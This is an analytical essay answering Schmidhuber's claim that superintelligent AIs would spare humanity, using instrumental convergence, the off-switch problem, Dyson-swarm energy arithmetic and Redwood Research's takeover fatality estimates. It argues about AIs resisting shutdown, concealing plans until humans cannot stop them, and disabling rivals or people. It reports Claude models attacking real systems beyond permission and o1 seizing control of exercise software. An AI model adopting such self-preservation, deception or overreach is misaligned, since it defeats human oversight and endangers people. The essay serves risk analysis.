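Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly fears that AIs will reshape the world and keep humans as a protected curiosity, like zoo animals, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026). Such a zoo would fulfil Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will want to protect life, but it would be an existential catastrophe if humans could never leave.

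Great apes fascinate people more than almost any other animals, yet every species except ours is endangered, largely because people have cleared their forests and hunted them. The people who cut down the forests were usually not the ones who found apes fascinating. Life could be endangered in the same way among Schmidhuber's many AIs if the few that cared about it did not decide what happened to it.

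### What happens to ants

Schmidhuber compares the later period, when AIs have lost interest in humans, to our relations with ants. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that being cleverer than ants does not make people want to kill them, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

Schmidhuber is right that intelligence does not imply a wish to exterminate. But builders often destroy ants' nests without any such wish, because the nests are in the way of a road. Ants survive this as a group because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live in a crack in the pavement. Humans need farmland and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Even if humanity survived as well as ants do, individual people could still be killed.

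Schmidhuber partly concedes the point. When the interviewer from The Hindu asked whether humans could die out like the Neanderthals, he said no, and noted that there are still lots of frogs. He then admitted that humans have accidentally exterminated many species without knowing they existed. Those species died out even though people were indifferent to them.

Current AI systems provide some evidence that AI can cause harm without hostility. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Their task was to find a hidden piece of information, and they searched for it on real computers unrelated to the exercise.

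Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away signs that their targets were real. When researchers replayed parts of the worst case with clearer signs, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in these four cases tried to conceal anything or had a goal beyond the exercise.

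This supports one step in the case against Schmidhuber, because it shows that a capable system can harm bystanders simply by pursuing its task too narrowly. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. People had told these models to attack something, and the usual safeguards were off. The models were also not wholly indifferent. One stopped when it realised its target was real, though it usually kept going in reruns. Another attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that it had no permission. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the model that did so most often.

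An optimist could also point out that most current AIs behave rather well most of the time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, was over how much we can infer from this about future AIs.

### The off switch and the rival

Humans differ from ants in another way that matters here. No ant can switch a person off, or build a rival to one.

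Schmidhuber argues that beings mostly compete and cooperate with others like themselves. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He told The Hindu that the time to be afraid of others is when you "share goals and have to fight for it". Competitors are often alike, but farmers fight locusts because both want the same wheat. An AI and its owners could be just as different and still both want control of a data centre. Schmidhuber also predicts in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that AIs whose goals partly conflict with ours will compete for physical resources. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they will have no conflict with us.

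Because of instrumental convergence, even an AI with no interest in humans has a reason to resist being switched off, like Omohundro's chess robot. Schmidhuber's formula adds up a curious agent's rewards until its death, so an agent that dies early loses everything it would have learned afterwards. If it expects to run for another 10,000 days, with the same reward each day, and sees a 1 per cent chance that people will switch it off tomorrow, removing that chance is worth about 100 days of learning.

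Engineers could try to give the AI a reason to accept the switch. In the talk transcribed by MIRI, Yudkowsky describes a robot built to fill a cauldron. It scores 1 for a full cauldron until somebody presses a button, and after that scores 1 for shutting down safely. If shutting down is the easier way to score, the robot has a reason to provoke people into pressing the button, or to press it itself. If filling the cauldron is easier, it has a reason to stop them. Researchers then tried adjusting the scores so that the robot would expect to do equally well either way. But the robot then acted as though nobody would ever press the button, so it had no reason to keep the button connected. Yudkowsky called this an open problem at the time.

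An AI might not have to kill anyone to keep people from switching it off. It might only need to copy itself elsewhere or control its own power supply. Preventing a rival would be harder, because people who had built one superintelligence could probably build another with the same abilities and a different goal. An AI with no interest in humans as such would therefore still have a strong interest in what they were building, and might have to take away all their advanced computers.

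### Would a much stronger AI need to fear us?

Schmidhuber's best answer would be that a superintelligence would be far too strong to worry about humans. He comes close to saying this when he compares us to frogs, which are too weak to threaten people. His expectation that there will be many AIs also supports this answer, because one more machine built by humans might hardly matter among thousands.

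This answer works best for an AI that is already far ahead of humans. Before then, the AI has to get through a period when humans can still stop it.

| Stage | Does the AI need humans? | Can humans stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes, for chips, electricity and repairs | Yes |
| In between | No | Perhaps, by switching it off or building a rival |
| Far ahead | No | Hardly |

At the early stage, an AI that killed the people who ran the power stations would soon lose its electricity, so its dependence gives humans some protection. The greatest danger comes when the AI can manage without people but they can still stop it. It then has a motive to disable them and no practical need to keep them working. It might foresee this stage and behave well until then. In Yudkowsky's fable about an AI built to produce smiles, the AI realises that its programmers would change its goal if they knew its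 plans, so it behaves in ways that reassure them.

Nobody knows how long the dangerous period would last. MIRI points out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But an AI that had to build its own hardware, unlike a Go program, could take years. A longer period would give people more warning, but it would also give the AI more time to regard them as a threat.

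Even an AI far ahead of humans might not leave them alone. As it gets stronger, humans threaten it less, but removing any remaining threat also takes less effort. Someone who isn't afraid of wasps may still remove a nest from the porch if it takes only a minute. Schmidhuber expects the AIs to have mostly moved away by then, because space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth.

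## The Sun's energy: would an AI expanding into space spare Earth?

In June 2017 Schmidhuber told a United Nations meeting in Geneva why he expects superintelligent AIs to leave Earth. He said they will realise that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere", as TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quotes him, but in space. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), a rough transcript of the session, he added that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light and that the rest is "wasted". His space-expansion argument is that an AI has little reason to fight humans for Earth if nearly everything it could want is elsewhere.

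His figure is right. Yudkowsky uses it too, but to argue that the AIs would let Earth go dark.

### One number, two conclusions

Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the planet's own radius, R. By the time the light has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6,371 km)² / (4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

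or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers advocates of faster AI development who say that the solar system has room for everybody. He imagines AIs enclosing the Sun in a shell of collectors. Leaving a hole for Earth would lose them 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. He compares them to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who won't send someone $77 just because he is rich, although $77 is about the same share of his $170 billion fortune.

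Arnault could easily afford to give the money, but he would also have to want to. Schmidhuber's argument likewise needs a reason for the AIs to leave Earth alone, and it doesn't include one. If most resources are in space, AIs will probably go there, but they could still take what is here. A mining company that finds a huge deposit abroad doesn't close its small mine at home while the small mine still makes money. Schmidhuber also said of the wasted sunlight, "It's not going to stay like that." If the AIs collect that sunlight, they could also block the light that reaches Earth, depending on where they put their collectors.

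The comparison with Arnault is slightly unfair. Asking him for $77 is different from asking him not to take $77 that you already have and need to live on, and most billionaires would probably agree not to take it. But they would agree because of conscience or the law, and the dispute is about whether AIs would have anything similar.

### Mercury in 31 years

Schmidhuber expects AIs to spread through the solar system before they reach the rest of the galaxy. In 2016 he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. The belt lies beyond Mars, so factories there would not shade Earth. But a solar panel at Mercury's distance from the Sun collects nearly 50 times as much energy as the same panel in the belt.

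Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) gives a reason to expand into space quickly. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and he estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10¹⁴ potential human lives. He was thinking of a good human future, but an AI designed to make paperclips could calculate the paperclips lost to delay in the same way. It would probably start by using the Sun's energy, since the next star is more than four light years away.

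In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg, both at the Oxford institute that Bostrom then directed, worked out how such a project could go. They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors orbiting the Sun to capture much of its light.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, about 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that is used to launch material into space. At about 9 megajoules per kilogram, this lifts a million tonnes a year. If half of that material is usable, it makes roughly 130 square kilometres of collectors, which send power back to Mercury to lift more. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place, but Mercury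 is still gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed fully automated mining and manufacturing, and they did not predict that anyone would do this.

Mercury has far more material than the swarm needs. Half of the planet would make mirrors 0.5 millimetres thick, but a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts would be enough. This somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's best-known line about AI, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", since all human bodies together weigh less than two trillionths as much as Mercury. A completely indifferent AI might collect our atoms anyway, but losing sunlight is the more serious worry.

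Once the swarm is running, launching probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output, if each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. Using only one per cent of the sunlight, the launches would take at most about 25 days. An AI that only wanted to leave would therefore hardly need to dim the Sun, but it would have no obvious reason to dismantle a working swarm afterwards.

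### Too hot, then too dark

Physics supports Schmidhuber in one respect, because an AI that wants to compute on the scale of a star will have to do it away from Earth. Computers turn the energy they use into heat, and Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. If machines on Earth used about a hundred times as much energy as humanity does now, they would add heat equal to 1 per cent of the energy Earth gets from the Sun and warm the planet by about 0.7°C, even if they emitted no greenhouse gases. At ten thousand times humanity's current use, the warming would exceed 50°C. A swarm of machines in space can radiate heat from a far larger area.

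Machines can work at temperatures that kill people, so the heat would make Earth unlivable for us before it forced the machines to leave. If their energy use doubled every year, it would grow from a hundred times ours to ten thousand times ours in under seven years.

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of mirrors would have the same total area as a complete sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, so if it left no gaps, almost no direct sunlight would reach Earth. People would notice little change for more than 25 years, then lose nearly all their daylight within a few years. Earth might still receive some of the swarm's waste heat as infrared radiation, so how cold it became would depend on where the collectors sent that heat. But plants can't grow on infrared, and nearly all human food depends on plants.

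### What would a clear view of the Sun cost?

Yudkowsky's figure counts only the light that lands on Earth, as if the Sun were a point. But the Sun is a disc half a degree wide in our sky. Light from all over the disc converges on us, and it is still spread over a wide area when it passes Mercury's distance, about 0.387 of the way here. A hole that lets all of it through needs a radius of

r ≈ 0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,371 km ≈ 429,000 km,

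where 696,000 km is the radius of the Sun. The hole would be more than twice as wide as the distance from Earth to the Moon. On a sphere with a radius a of 57.9 million km, it takes up

πr² / 4πa² = r² / 4a² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

of the surface. That is 30,000 times Earth's share of the light, because most of what passes through the hole misses us.

The hole must also follow Earth around the Sun. Collectors can't stay out of the way, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per lap, but they could turn edge-on whenever they passed in front of Earth. If that timing proved too difficult, they could turn edge-on at every crossing, which would leave a permanent clear ring taking up r/a of the sphere, or about 0.7 per cent.

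An AI would give up much less energy if it captured all the Sun's light and beamed suitable light to Earth. If a third of the energy used for this reached us, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate for power sent to Mercury, replacing our sunlight would take three times Yudkowsky's figure.

| How the AI keeps Earth lit | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of Arnault's fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up only the light that lands on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
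| Beams replacement light to Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | $230 |
| Opens a hole that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Keeps a permanent ring clear | 0.7 per cent | $1.3 billion |

An AI could spare the energy even for the ring. But it would have to design any of these arrangements deliberately and maintain it as collectors drifted and failed, for as long as anyone lived on Earth. An AI that ignored humans would do neither, which is a serious problem for the indifference argument.

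### Would a little concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and others have replied to Yudkowsky and Soares that if an AI would give up so little by sparing Earth, it might need only a very slight reason to do so. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and would deprive them of well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Similarly, Bostrom calculated in a 2003 paper that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which implies that a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value. An AI that settled the whole Milky Way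 could give up the Sun and still have about 250 billion other stars.

Schmidhuber could make a better argument than the one he made in Geneva, because the AIs would give up so little by sparing Earth. Even if they lost almost all their fascination with their origins, the little that remained might be enough for them to leave Earth its sunlight. But records of us might also satisfy that remaining interest.

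Soares has answered that getting an AI to care about us even slightly, in the right way, is nearly as hard as solving alignment as a whole. An AI with a faint interest in something like humans might prefer to build an improved version of them. It might also faintly dislike us, and when sparing us would take very little of its resources, even a slight preference can decide whether it does.

This is a good objection to relying on slight concern, but it doesn't make extinction nearly certain. That would require the AI's concern for us to be absent, distorted or outweighed in almost every case. Today's AIs learn from human writing, which is full of concern for human survival, so it would not be very surprising if they kept some of that concern.

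Redwood Research estimates that if AIs took over against their developers' wishes, there is about an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. It sees about a 20 per cent chance that such a slight motive would fail, for example because an AI was too impatient to wait even a month or never got round to something that mattered so little to it. Including other dangers, such as killings during the takeover itself, it estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. Redwood Research stresses that these are rough guesses.

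Slight concern for humans could also fail to protect Earth if AIs were racing one another. A singleton would lose very little by waiting a month, so even a trace of concern could be enough to make it wait, but an AI with rivals might lose nearly everything. Schmidhuber's prediction of many competing AIs is therefore less reassuring here than it was when the worry was a single all-powerful machine.

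Even if humans survived, they might lose Earth. An AI could boil the oceans and put people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which Redwood Research thinks might take only about a trillionth of its resources. If humans never regained any say over their future, this would still be an existential catastrophe.

### An AI that has had enough

The economics writer Noah Smith suggests that AIs might not want all that energy. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) says he is not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he argues that an AI able to rewrite its utility function could make itself perfectly content, and would then be a "harmless stoner" with no use for infinite energy.

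A Gödel machine would normally reject that rewrite, since it evaluates changes against its present goal. Yudkowsky's more practical objection is that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build hard-working ones to save itself effort. And among many AIs, a single one that tried to capture all the sunlight could be enough to deprive Earth of it, unless the others stopped it.

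His evidence that training produces persistent AIs is an incident with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. In a security exercise, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a way to control the software running the exercise, then started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. This shows how hard a model can work at a task, but not that it would go on seeking more without limit, since a model can go to great lengths to find one hidden file without needing a second.

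### Could humans buy their sunlight?

According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 of each for itself, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

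The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Suppose an AI could use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth 100, while humans could use it to make goods worth 1 to the AI. The AI would gain at most 1 by trading with humans, and 100 minus the cost of taking the sunlight if it took it, so trade would protect humans only if that cost was above 99. Yudkowsky points out that after cars arrived, some horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

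An AI only a little stronger than we are could easily lose that much in a war with us, but one that had taken Mercury apart would be very unlikely to.

Smith also proposes developing space faster, so that humans and AIs compete less over scarce resources. Machines can cope with space much better than people can, and companies are already trying to put data centres there. This would help if the AIs cared slightly about humans or wanted to avoid a fight that used up resources, because they would give up even less by leaving us alone. It would do little to protect us from an AI that had neither reason to spare us, just as Arnault would not send you $77 if he were richer. It could even backfire, because factories that let AIs do without Earth's land would let them do without humans too.

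### While the AIs still need Earth

Someone has to build the first machines and get them to Mercury before any of this can happen. Until AIs have the self-improving hardware that Schmidhuber considers necessary, they will depend on human mines, chip factories and rockets.

Nobody knows how much equipment the AIs would need before they could manage without us. Armstrong and Sandberg take their cautious upper limit for a self-copying machine from a 1980 design for a space probe. That machine would weigh 500 tonnes, a little more than the International Space Station, and take 500 years to copy itself. The one in their main calculations weighs 30 grams. If the light design is possible, a single rocket launch could end the AIs' dependence on us, whereas the heavy one would give people centuries of warning.

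Trade would favour us during this period, because the AIs could not get what they needed more easily elsewhere. People could refuse to launch anything until the AIs agreed to keep Earth lit. But decades later, when the AIs no longer needed us, they would keep that promise only if they valued keeping promises, if they cared at least slightly about us, or if other AIs would punish them for breaking it.
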